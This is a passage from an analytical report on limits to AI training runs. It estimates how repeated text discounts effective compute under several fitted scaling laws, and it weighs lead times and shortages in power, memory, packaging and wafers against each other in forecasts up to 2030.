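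2. Take the actual budget and find the model size and number of epochs that give the lowest loss on the fixed corpus.
3. Read off that loss.
4. Find the smallest amount of computing that would reach the same loss if new text were unlimited.

Dividing the effective compute from step 4 by the actual compute gives a discount factor. A factor of 1 means no discount. A factor of 0.6 means that a developer using 100 FLOP reaches the loss that 60 FLOP would have reached with enough text, as if it had 40 per cent fewer chips.

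Two of Chai and Xiong's measured runs illustrate the discount factor without relying on a fitted law. A model with 1 billion parameters made four passes over 1 billion tokens and reached 0.9791 bits per byte. A model with 511 million parameters made one pass over 4 billion tokens and reached 0.9788, a difference within their margin of error. The second run took about half the computing, so the discount factor for the first is at most about 0.5. It could be lower, because the smaller model had only eight tokens per parameter, and a better-balanced run on new text might have reached the same score with less computing.

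Usually there is no matching pair of runs, and the calculation needs a law. The saturating law of Muennighoff and colleagues makes it easy, because they set the exponents for model size and text equal, at α = 0.353. Let m be the model's size as a multiple of the compute-optimal size at onset, and R the number of epochs, so that m × R is the overshoot. Their fit turns these into effective multiples:

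n = 1 + 5.3 × (1 − e^(−(m−1)/5.3))

d = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15.4))

The first formula does for surplus parameters what the second does for repeated tokens. At onset the two terms of the loss are equal, so the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) shrinks to (n^−α + d^−α)/2 of its value at onset. With unlimited text, a run with k times the onset computing would have √k times the parameters and √k times the tokens, and its reducible loss would shrink to k^(−α/2). Setting the two equal gives

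k = [(n^−α + d^−α)/2]^(−2/α)

where k is the effective compute as a multiple of onset. The floor E and the size of the corpus both drop out. For an overshoot of 10, the best split is a model 2.7 times the onset size trained for 3.7 epochs. That gives n = 2.5 and d = 3.4, the reducible loss falls to 0.686 of its onset value, and k is about 8.5.

The product n × d gives a quick check on k, which never exceeds it and is close to it when n and d are similar. Here the product is also 8.5. The loss exponent α has little effect, since raising it to 0.5 lowers the highest value k can reach from 95 to 92. The result depends almost entirely on the constants 5.3 and 15.4.

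### Galactica, a model that was short of text

Muennighoff and colleagues apply their law to Galactica, a 2022 family of models trained mostly on scientific writing. The largest had 120 billion parameters and made 4.25 passes over 106 billion unique tokens. With their constants, the onset point for that corpus is a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained with 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The actual run used about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 94 times as much. They conclude that training a 40-billion-parameter model for 12.75 passes would have been a better use of the same computing.

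Their paper also reports a simpler fit to the same 182 runs, in which repeated text loses value but surplus parameters do not. It explains 74 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 78 per cent for the main fit, and its constant for repeated text is 2.9 instead of 15.4. The table gives Galactica's effective compute under each fit, as a multiple of onset.

| Split of the computing | Both lose value | Only repeated text loses value |
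|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters, 4.25 epochs (the actual run) | 24 | 46 |
| 40 billion parameters, 12.75 epochs | 42 | 28 |

The two fits disagree about which run was better, but they nearly agree on how much effective compute a well-planned run could have got from the corpus, somewhere above 40 times onset, or a little under half the compute the developers used. The best split between size and epochs is in dispute (the refit by Lovelace and colleagues also found that surplus parameters barely lose value). Effective compute is still useful for forecasting because the loss is fairly flat around the best split, so an error in the split affects the forecast much less than it affects the model.

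### A corpus of 100 trillion tokens

Suppose a frontier developer has U = 10^14 unique tokens, and assume 20 tokens per parameter. One pass through the data then suits a dense model with 5 trillion parameters, and the onset point is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The results below use Muennighoff and colleagues' constants, which imply 19.6 tokens per parameter, close to the assumed 20.

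| Computing (FLOP) | Overshoot | Parameters | Epochs | Effective compute (multiple of onset) | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^27 | 1 | 5 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 × 10^27 | 3 | 8 trillion | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| 3 × 10^28 | 10 | 14 trillion | 3.7 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| 9 × 10^28 | 30 | 22 trillion | 6.9 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 3 × 10^29 | 100 | 36 trillion | 14 | 43 | 0.43 |
| 9 × 10^29 | 300 | 58 trillion | 26 | 70 | 0.23 |
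| 3 × 10^30 | 1,000 | 99 trillion | 50 | 90 | 0.09 |

Below the onset point the factor is 1, because a compute-optimal run needs less text than the developer has. Above it, the loss grows slowly at first. At three times the onset compute, the developer loses 4 per cent, and at ten times it loses no more than it would from a 15 per cent cut in its chips. Effective compute never exceeds about 95 times onset, or 2.9 × 10^29 FLOP, however large the budget, because beyond that neither repeating the text nor enlarging the model adds any more.

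The average factor overstates the value of the last FLOP spent. Going from 30 to 100 times onset adds 70 units of computing but 23 units of effective compute, so each new FLOP is worth about a third of one spent on fresh text. Between 300 and 1,000 times onset, each new FLOP is worth about 0.03 of one spent on fresh text. If computing grew fivefold a year from the onset point, effective compute would grow 4.6 times in the first year, 3.8 times in the second, 2.8 in the third and 1.7 in the fourth.

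The reducible loss falls only from about 0.034 at onset to about 0.015 at the flat end of the curve. Because this fall of 0.019 covers a hundredfold range of effective compute, small errors in predicting the loss become large errors in effective compute.

The overshoot is inversely proportional to the square of the corpus size, so halving the corpus quadruples it. For a developer with 3 × 10^28 FLOP, a corpus of 100 trillion tokens gives an overshoot of 10 and a factor of 0.85. If the corpus turns out to be 50 trillion tokens, the overshoot is 40 and the factor is 0.61. If it is 200 trillion, the overshoot is 2.5 and the factor is 0.98.

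The table also applies its law to a model with 5 trillion parameters, more than 500 times the size of the largest model in the fit, which had about 9 billion. The runs don't show that the constant of 15.4 holds at that size. The simpler fit, in which only text loses value, gives 8.5 at an overshoot of 10 and 48 at 100, so the choice between the two fits matters little in this range. But both fits come from the same runs, so both are limited by what those runs covered.

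### Repetition worth a tenth of the corpus

For 20 tokens per parameter and 5 trillion parameters, the point estimates in Qin and colleagues' formula for the ceiling on repetition give

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(5 × 10^12) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 11.99 = −2.32

so R* is about 0.1. Endless repetition would add a tenth to the effective text, where the constant in Muennighoff and colleagues' law adds more than 15 times the corpus. A developer would collect 90 per cent of that small gain in the first quarter of a second pass.

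Making the model larger does not change this ceiling. On a fixed corpus, adding parameters lowers U/N, which raises R*, but it also raises N, which lowers R*. The exponents are so close that the two effects cancel, leaving R* roughly proportional to U^−0.42. Under the point estimates, then, repetition is worthless at the frontier because the corpus is so large.

Converting R* to effective compute also requires a loss law, and Qin and colleagues' constants are unsuitable for this. They imply a compute-optimal ratio of about 100 tokens per parameter for 12 billion tokens but 0.8 for 100 trillion, and the latter would require a model with 130 trillion parameters. The table below keeps the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and Muennighoff and colleagues' loss constants, and changes only the ceiling on repetition and the treatment of larger models. The figures are multiples of the onset computing.

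| Ceiling on repetition | Surplus parameters | Overshoot 10 | Overshoot 100 | Unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4 | Lose value gradually | 8.5 | 43 | 95 |
| 15.4 | None: the model stays at 5 trillion | 5.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | Keep their full value | 6.5 | 20 | 61 |
| 0.1 | Lose value gradually | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | None: the model stays at 5 trillion | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With the low ceiling, a developer that only repeats its text comes close to a hard limit at 1.1 times onset. Training a larger model eases that limit. The third row uses the same form as Qin and colleagues, a Chinchilla-type term in which extra parameters are as useful on a small corpus as on a large one. That assumption is optimistic, since Xu and colleagues found that a small corpus hurts larger models more. If the benefit of surplus parameters fades as in the first row, the run stops improving at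 about five times onset. A developer whose computing grows fivefold a year would reach that point about a year after onset.

There are good reasons to doubt the low ceiling. The largest model in this fit had 600 million parameters, so the calculation extends it by a factor of more than 8,000. The 95 per cent interval for the size exponent runs from −0.55 to −0.35. If the ceiling for a 100-million-parameter model stays at its fitted value of 8.3 and only the exponent varies across that interval, the ceiling at 5 trillion parameters ranges from 0.02 to 0.19. The exponent also depends on which runs stay in the fit. It is −0.63 with all 356 runs and settles near −0.41 only after Qin and colleagues drop the ten or more that fit worst. With any of these values, repeating data would still help little at this scale. That conclusion can be avoided only if the law has the wrong form. Chai and Xiong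 give reason to suspect that it does, since they found almost no effect of model size in their main grid.

The two laws predict very different values for a second pass over the text. The table gives these values relative to new text, with 20 unique tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Qin and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 billion | 0.69 | 0.97 |
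| 100 billion | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 5 trillion | 0.10 | 0.97 |

A direct test would be to train a 10-billion-parameter model on eight passes over 200 billion tokens. With the same loss constants, the two ceilings give losses nearly 0.04 apart, about six times the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong treat as real. The run would take about 10^23 FLOP, around 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Neither study behind the two laws included a run like this.

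### Whether the harm shrinks with the loss

Both laws so far treat the harm from repetition as missing tokens in the text term, so the harm shrinks with that term as the corpus grows. Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss, P × (R−1) × N/U, that depends only on ratios. A 5-trillion-parameter model has the same penalty as a 5-million-parameter one if the ratios match. At the frontier, where little reducible loss remains, that penalty is a much larger share of it.

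A run at 16 times the onset computing, with four times the parameters and four epochs, has a penalty of 0.6 × P. If repeated data otherwise counted as new, the reducible loss would fall from 0.034 to 0.021 before adding the penalty.

| Value of P | Where it comes from | Penalty | Effective compute (multiple of onset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | The runs of Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.002 | 10 |
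| 0.007 | Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 0.004 | 5.7 |
| 0.023 | Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | 0.014 | 0.9 |

The saturating law gives about 12 for the same run. With ordinary weight decay, the penalty cancels the entire gain, and the developer would do better to stop near one epoch. A change in training recipe that moves the loss by a hundredth would hardly matter in a small experiment, but here it determines whether the run is useful.

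The largest published run on repeated data, Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs, can be read either way. It had almost the same ratios as this example, and its loss was 0.5 per cent, or roughly 0.01, higher than with new text. The reducible loss at that scale was about 0.32 on their constants, nearly ten times the reducible loss at the frontier. If the extra 0.01 stays constant as the model and corpus grow together, the frontier run's effective compute is less than about 1.5 times onset. If it shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, the effective compute is about 12 times onset.

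This seems to be the main question in judging how gradual the data limit is. Chai and Xiong's grid of small models favours an added penalty, but those models were trained without weight decay. If a developer tunes its recipe, it would be odd for the penalty to stay constant while the rest of the loss shrinks. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) makes a similar objection to existing advice on how to split computing, including advice from Lovelace and colleagues and from Bryant and Liu. It argues that this advice leads to poor choices because it keeps training settings such as weight decay the same at every scale. Step 2 of the calculation should therefore search over the recipe as well as the model size and epochs. A discount factor calculated from a fixed recipe is likely to be too harsh.

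### What more text would be worth

Every way round the shortage is a further step on the same cost curve, and the calculation shows how much computing a step is worth. On the saturating law, a developer at an overshoot of 10 that finds another 100 trillion tokens raises its effective compute from 8.5 to about 9.8 times the old onset. Buying about 20 per cent more computing would have the same effect. At an overshoot of 100, doubling the text raises effective compute from 43 to 70 times the old onset, which would otherwise take three times the computing. With the ceiling of 0.1 and fading parameters, doubling the text nearly doubles effective compute at an overshoot of only 10, and no amount of extra computing could achieve that.

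These figures set an upper limit on what a developer should pay for text. Roughly in order of how soon they become worthwhile, the steps are:

- a larger model, which the table for the 100-trillion-token corpus already includes;
- licensed text, such as books and news archives, which costs money per token and so pays off once the computing it replaces costs more;
- other media, meaning images, audio and video, whose worth in text tokens a developer would have to measure before adding them to U;
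- synthetic text, which costs computing to generate and which Qin and colleagues expect to be ineffective, in the form of paraphrases, for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

The last of these expectations is another long extrapolation and covers paraphrases by one small language model, so it is weak evidence about better generators.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how well code can stand in for natural language. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, replacing part of the natural language with Python. Average scores on 19 language tasks held up until code made up half the tokens, then dropped quickly. They suggest doubling a corpus with code and then making four passes over it, which they expect to be about as good as having eight times the unique text. But a frontier corpus already contains a great deal of code, and a developer that has counted it in U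 cannot count it again.

The same experiments suggest that discarding less text is a simpler step for some corpora. Removing documents that share a 100-character passage cut a pool of 178 billion tokens to 21 billion without improving the models' performance on the tasks, though Muennighoff and colleagues note that removing duplicates may still reduce memorisation. Keeping only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best did improve performance. Filtering helped more on a noisier web corpus. Relaxing a filter increases U but lowers the value per token, so a developer needs a trial run to tell whether the onset point has moved.

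## How firm the limits on power and chips are

A developer short of text can buy more in several forms, each more expensive or less useful than the last. How firm the limits on power and chips are depends mainly on how far ahead the developer plans, though people often describe both as unavailable at any price.

### Lead times

Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how lead time grows with a developer's investment in computing.

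| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

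Across the table, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. A developer whose run starts in six months can use only the options in the first two rows, and its chips must come from what factories are already making. With three years' notice, it can use every option except the last. The supply for a run is therefore almost fixed at short notice and grows with longer lead times.

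The larger projects take years because many steps have to happen one after another. To upgrade a chip factory, the owner waits 12 to 18 months for equipment, then installs it and adjusts the process until most of the chips work. A new factory also needs permits and a building. Construction alone takes about three years at the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips.

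Longer lead times slow the growth of computing because investors prefer to see the returns from one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing and was increasing that 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. When Epoch AI included accumulating delays, its estimate moved to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold step would move the date only to 2032 or 2033, so the forecast depends heavily on how the delays compound.

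A developer could avoid much of the delay by ordering several stages at once, at the risk of losing far more money. Construction can also go faster than usual, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the one to two years typical for a project of that size. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold step might add as little as four months. It also expects training runs to keep growing for a year or two after growth in a developer's total computing slows, because the developer can use a larger share of its chips for training.

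### What power costs and how long it takes

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need in 2030 if runs kept growing at the usual rate. The run would use 5,000 times the computing of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Very few industrial sites draw more than 1 GW.

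Epoch AI then estimated that paying for the power plants itself would add 20 per cent to what a developer spends on chips. An Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000 and draws 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A gas plant that captures its carbon costs about $2,500 per kilowatt, so the capacity for each chip costs roughly $4,000. The electricity costs another $2,000. A plant without carbon capture costs about a third as much.

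Epoch AI expected the 20 per cent to rise to 40 per cent by 2030 because it assumed that computing per dollar would double every two years and computing per watt every three. At those rates, a dollar spent on chips in 2030 would buy hardware that needed twice as much power. Newer figures do not support that doubling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), computing per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years and computing per watt about every 2.7, and the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. Over six years, those rates would raise 20 per cent to about 23 per cent.

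Power costs little compared with the chips that use it, but getting more of it takes time. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that a developer could greatly expand its power supply within three to five years of deciding to, using gas or solar plants that take under two years to build. But new transmission lines took about ten years, and new power plants waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the US grid. Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training runs before chips did.

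The American grid's spare capacity has shrunk since. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on chips and data centres, forecast in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that American data centres will add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW a year of firm capacity, rising to just over 20 GW. Firm capacity is the output that operators can count on when supply is tightest, so a new solar farm adds little where many others already produce at the same hours. They estimate that the grid will have no spare firm capacity from 2027.

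PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, secured a reserve of 14.4 per cent above expected demand in its auction for 2027–28, about 6.5 GW short of its 20 per cent target. Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver gas turbines and large transformers, up from about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore estimate that a new gas plant takes at least four years to develop, longer than the two to three years in the table above. They also describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without penalty.

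### Ways round a local power limit

A developer that cannot get enough electricity from the grid can generate its own. The Information reported that the grid operator could supply only eight of a possible 20 buildings at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, until new transmission lines arrived. On-site generation avoids that wait. Rabobank puts delivery times at 90 days for fuel cells and three to seven years for the largest turbines. *The Great Power Up*, an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives one to three years for the engines that many sites use instead.

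Rabobank puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour and grid power at $90 to $95, and says power makes up 10 to 15 per cent of a data centre's total cost. At the midpoints of these ranges, on-site generation raises the total cost by about 5 per cent, and in the worst case by about 12 per cent.

Developers have also lowered the cost by accepting less reliable power. Data centres used to aim for 99.999 per cent uptime, which requires a lot of spare equipment. Many of Meta's own AI data centres aim for 99 per cent, which allows up to 3.7 days a year without power, and have no backup generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 GW of firm orders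 for on-site equipment by September 2026. That is about two and a half times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

Orders are weaker evidence than running plants, and SemiAnalysis has sold research on the growth of this market. ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints* reports the opposite view from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which argues that on-site generation does not solve the problem because the projects face large technical and regulatory obstacles of their own. Gas plants also need pipelines, which can take as much negotiation as power lines.

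Developers can also train one model at several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Each site works on part of a batch of text, and the sites then exchange their proposed changes to the model. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange requires two circuits, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million exchanges, far more than the run needs.

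The amount of data exchanged between sites matters more than the distance between them. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds through a single high-end network switch. Developers can shorten that by adding switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). Each site would still need a large power connection of more than 0.8 GW, and Epoch AI expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

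A longer run needs less power at any moment, but the 6 GW estimate for 2030 already includes most of this reduction. It assumes a run of 216 days, three times as long as Llama's. Extending the run to nine months, which Epoch AI considers the economic limit, would reduce the power to about 4.8 GW.

More efficient chips can do more computing on the same power connection. Since 2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing has doubled every seven, according to *AI energy use* and Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Power capacity has therefore grown 2.3 times a year and computing 3.3 times, so computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a developer that replaced all its chips after three years could do 2.7 times the computing on the same power. It would have to buy the new chips,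 so easing a power shortage this way adds to the demand on chip factories. The savings from lower-precision arithmetic are also running out, because chips already use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and have little room to go lower.

The quickest way for a developer to power a training run is to divert power it already uses for something else, which involves no lead time. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that the largest developer would hold a third of the power available to American AI data centres and could put 80 per cent of that into one run. Much of that capacity otherwise earns money by serving users. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. At $20 billion, moving 1 GW from customers to a nine-month training run would give up $15 billion in sales, far more than on-site generation would cost.

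### Packaging, memory and wafers

Chips have a longer supply chain than electricity, and chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest supplier. An AI chip has three main parts. The logic does the arithmetic, and factories print it on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS.

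Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of chip components went to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Component | Main makers | Share taken by the four designers | When it was the tightest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Nearly all in late 2024, then 80–85% | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
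| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in late 2025 | 2025, probably until the end of 2027 |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | About 11% | Not yet, but likely to tighten |

The packaging shortage passed fairly quickly. TSMC could process 14,000 to 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and planned to more than double that within a year. As its new lines started, packaging became easier to get and memory became the main constraint on supply.

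The memory shortage looks likely to last longer. In December 2025, a Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. All three makers say their 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory is effectively sold or promised to lead customers, and SK Hynix's main new plants won't reach volume production until 2028, according to IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026), a compilation of company disclosures and price data.

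Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but each conversion removes far more memory from phones, cars and computers than it adds to AI chips. A bit of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and their lithography machines, which would speed up the decision to build but wouldn't shorten construction.

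Logic wafers are easier to obtain because most of them go into other products. An AI chip designer can get more by outbidding phone and computer makers, without waiting for a new factory. Outbidding them becomes harder as AI takes a larger share of the wafers, which Epoch AI expects to happen as Nvidia's next chips move to a newer manufacturing process. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on more capacity and that its customers were still asking for more. Every new leading-edge factory also needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

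Even so, output is growing fast. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. A chip shortage therefore means that supply is growing more slowly than buyers want. Even a developer that cannot get all the chips it ordered will usually have far more computing power than it had a year earlier.

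### Who gets a fixed supply

While the supply of computing is nearly fixed, buyers who will pay more take it from others. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes this mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were buying computing faster than the industry could add it. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor. The deal transferred computing from xAI to Anthropic without requiring factories to make anything extra.

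One developer can grow this way much faster than the industry, but only until it holds most of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

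Serving users also competes with training for chips and power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens people want AI systems to process grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on Google's published totals and a few companies' usage. If demand grows even half that fast, developers will have to choose between training larger models and serving customers, and users who cannot pay the higher prices will move to smaller models.

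Contracts and government decisions, as well as price, determine who gets the supply. Buyers secure most of the memory through contracts signed a year or two earlier, so a late buyer may find little left to bid for. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its export controls at the end of 2024, and much of the supply that Chinese companies lost went to the four American designers.

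### Physics, permission and finance

Few of the obstacles are strictly physical. The speed of light limits training across distant sites, but only at a scale that no developer is near. Most of the others come from queues, permits or money, which have different remedies.

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What would ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for turbines, transformers and memory plants | Time | Earlier orders and more factories |
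| Dearer on-site power and rented chips | Price | Paying more |
| Permits, grid queues, local opposition, export controls | Permission | A political or regulatory decision |
| Paying for capacity before its returns are known | Finance | Higher revenue or more patient investors |

Permission to build limits the power supply more than talk of shortages suggests. In PJM's region, power projects totalling about 57 GW have passed the grid operator's studies and have either received a connection offer or signed an agreement. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements, largely because of permit refusals, supply delays and a lack of finance. Permitting caused 29 per cent of the changes to project schedules between 2023 and early 2026, and supply-chain delays caused 23 per cent. McKinsey's *Powering AI* reports that local opposition delayed 4 GW of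 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

The limits on power and chips depend heavily on institutions. The United States is short of power and China is short of chips, though the physics is the same in both countries. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured Chinese AI sites in 2025 and said that people there treated the energy supply as a solved problem (Fortune, 2025). China's chip shortage comes from export controls. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

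A limit that depends on a government's permission can still be firm. A government can lift an export control in a day, but a developer cannot buy that decision, and a county that rejects a data centre may keep rejecting it for years. For someone planning a particular training run, failing to get a permit has the same effect as failing to get a turbine.

Finance is likely to be the most important limit over longer periods. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers hold most of the supply of chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require that spending to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion. Spending that much is physically possible, but investors would do it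 only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

### Hard ceilings or rising costs

The case for sharp hardware limits is strongest over the next two years. No amount of money can make a memory plant that opens in 2028 produce chips in 2027, and outbidding a rival for chips doesn't increase the total supply. Unlike text, computing power has no substitute within a training run. A shortage of one input is also enough to stop training, so a developer with plenty of wafers and power still cannot train without memory. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold. The largest run's share of the supply therefore doubles every year, which cannot continue for long.

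The argument that limits on power and chips raise costs rather than stop growth is based on how earlier shortages turned out. Chip packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024, but the shortage eased within a year. Long waits for large turbines led developers to use engines and fuel cells, and a second-hand market in turbines has since grown up. The largest data centres kept doubling their power every ten months while forecasters were calling power the main obstacle, and by December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Buyers can also afford to pay far more. At Rabobank's prices, on-site generation costs about $40 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, or around $350 million a year for a 1 GW site that runs constantly, and such a site can earn tens of billions of dollars.

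Both arguments are sound, but the first applies to the whole industry in the short term, and the second applies to a single developer or over a longer period.

| Time until the run starts | One developer | The whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Under a year | Can rent or buy from others at a premium | Close to a hard ceiling |
| One to three years | Can reserve chips early and generate its own power | Power can grow where permits allow, but memory stays tight until about 2028 |
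| Four years or more | Limited mainly by money | Rising cost, limited by what investors will fund |

The middle row is the least certain. If the 75 GW of on-site equipment arrives on schedule, power will be a modest extra cost for most large American developers by 2028. If permits, pipelines or engine factories delay it, the grid's lack of spare capacity will hold back many of the same projects at once.

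Prices are a partial guide to how firm the limits are. When supply cannot grow, buyers should bid the price up until some drop out, so a 30 per cent rise in the price of a chip-hour suggests that the shortage in early 2026 was real but still moderate. But many buyers have long contracts and don't pay the current price. IntuitionLabs reports that high-bandwidth memory bought for immediate delivery costs far more than memory bought under long-term agreements. The gap between those two prices is probably a better guide than either price alone.

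## Deciding which limit comes first

One way to compare the limits is to convert each into the largest training run it would allow in a given year, then find the smallest. Epoch AI did this for 2030 in its 2024 analysis of scaling, repeatedly sampling the uncertain inputs at random to get a range for each limit.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 GW |
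| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 GW |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Batches of text that grow with the model |

Latency is the time chips take to finish one step and pass on the result. Training processes a model's layers in order and its batches one after another, so a run of fixed length can include only a limited number of steps.

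Epoch AI judged that power would limit training first and chips second. It called data the most uncertain limit and latency a distant one. It estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach the same level by then if it grew fourfold a year from the largest runs of 2024, so Epoch AI did not expect any of these limits to interrupt that growth before 2030.

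The ranking is uncertain because the ranges overlap. Sorting the limits by the lower ends of their ranges gives the order power, data, chips. If the ranges in the table are 80 per cent intervals, like those in Epoch AI's chart of the limits, and the errors in the power and data estimates are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in five chance that data would allow a smaller run than power.

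The data range is so wide partly because the computing needed grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in FLOP. Much of the uncertainty comes from images and video. Epoch AI estimated that an image or a second of video is worth between 2 and 290 tokens of text, with a central guess of 22.

### Newer figures

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, projects training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if growth continues at four to five times a year. Epoch AI found no clear obstacle to this in data, power, chips or latency, and named investment as the largest uncertainty. It estimated that there are 10^14 to 10^15 tokens of public human text and that training runs could use them all before 2030. It expected images, video and synthetic data to make up the shortfall, provided at least one proves useful enough.

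The same publication estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity. For its 2024 ranges, Epoch AI had assumed that one run could take about 26 per cent of the world's AI chips. If the share stayed at 2.5 per cent, the central 2024 estimate for chips would fall from 9 × 10^29 to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. The higher figure is what a developer could reach by concentrating its resources far more than anyone does now.

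Training runs are growing faster than the installed stock of chips, which Epoch AI expects to grow 2.3-fold a year. The largest run's share of that stock therefore roughly doubles each year and would reach 26 per cent around the start of 2029. After that, the growth of training runs would depend much more on growth in the stock.

### Epochs inside the data range

The data range already includes repetition. Epoch AI illustrates the top of it with a worked example:

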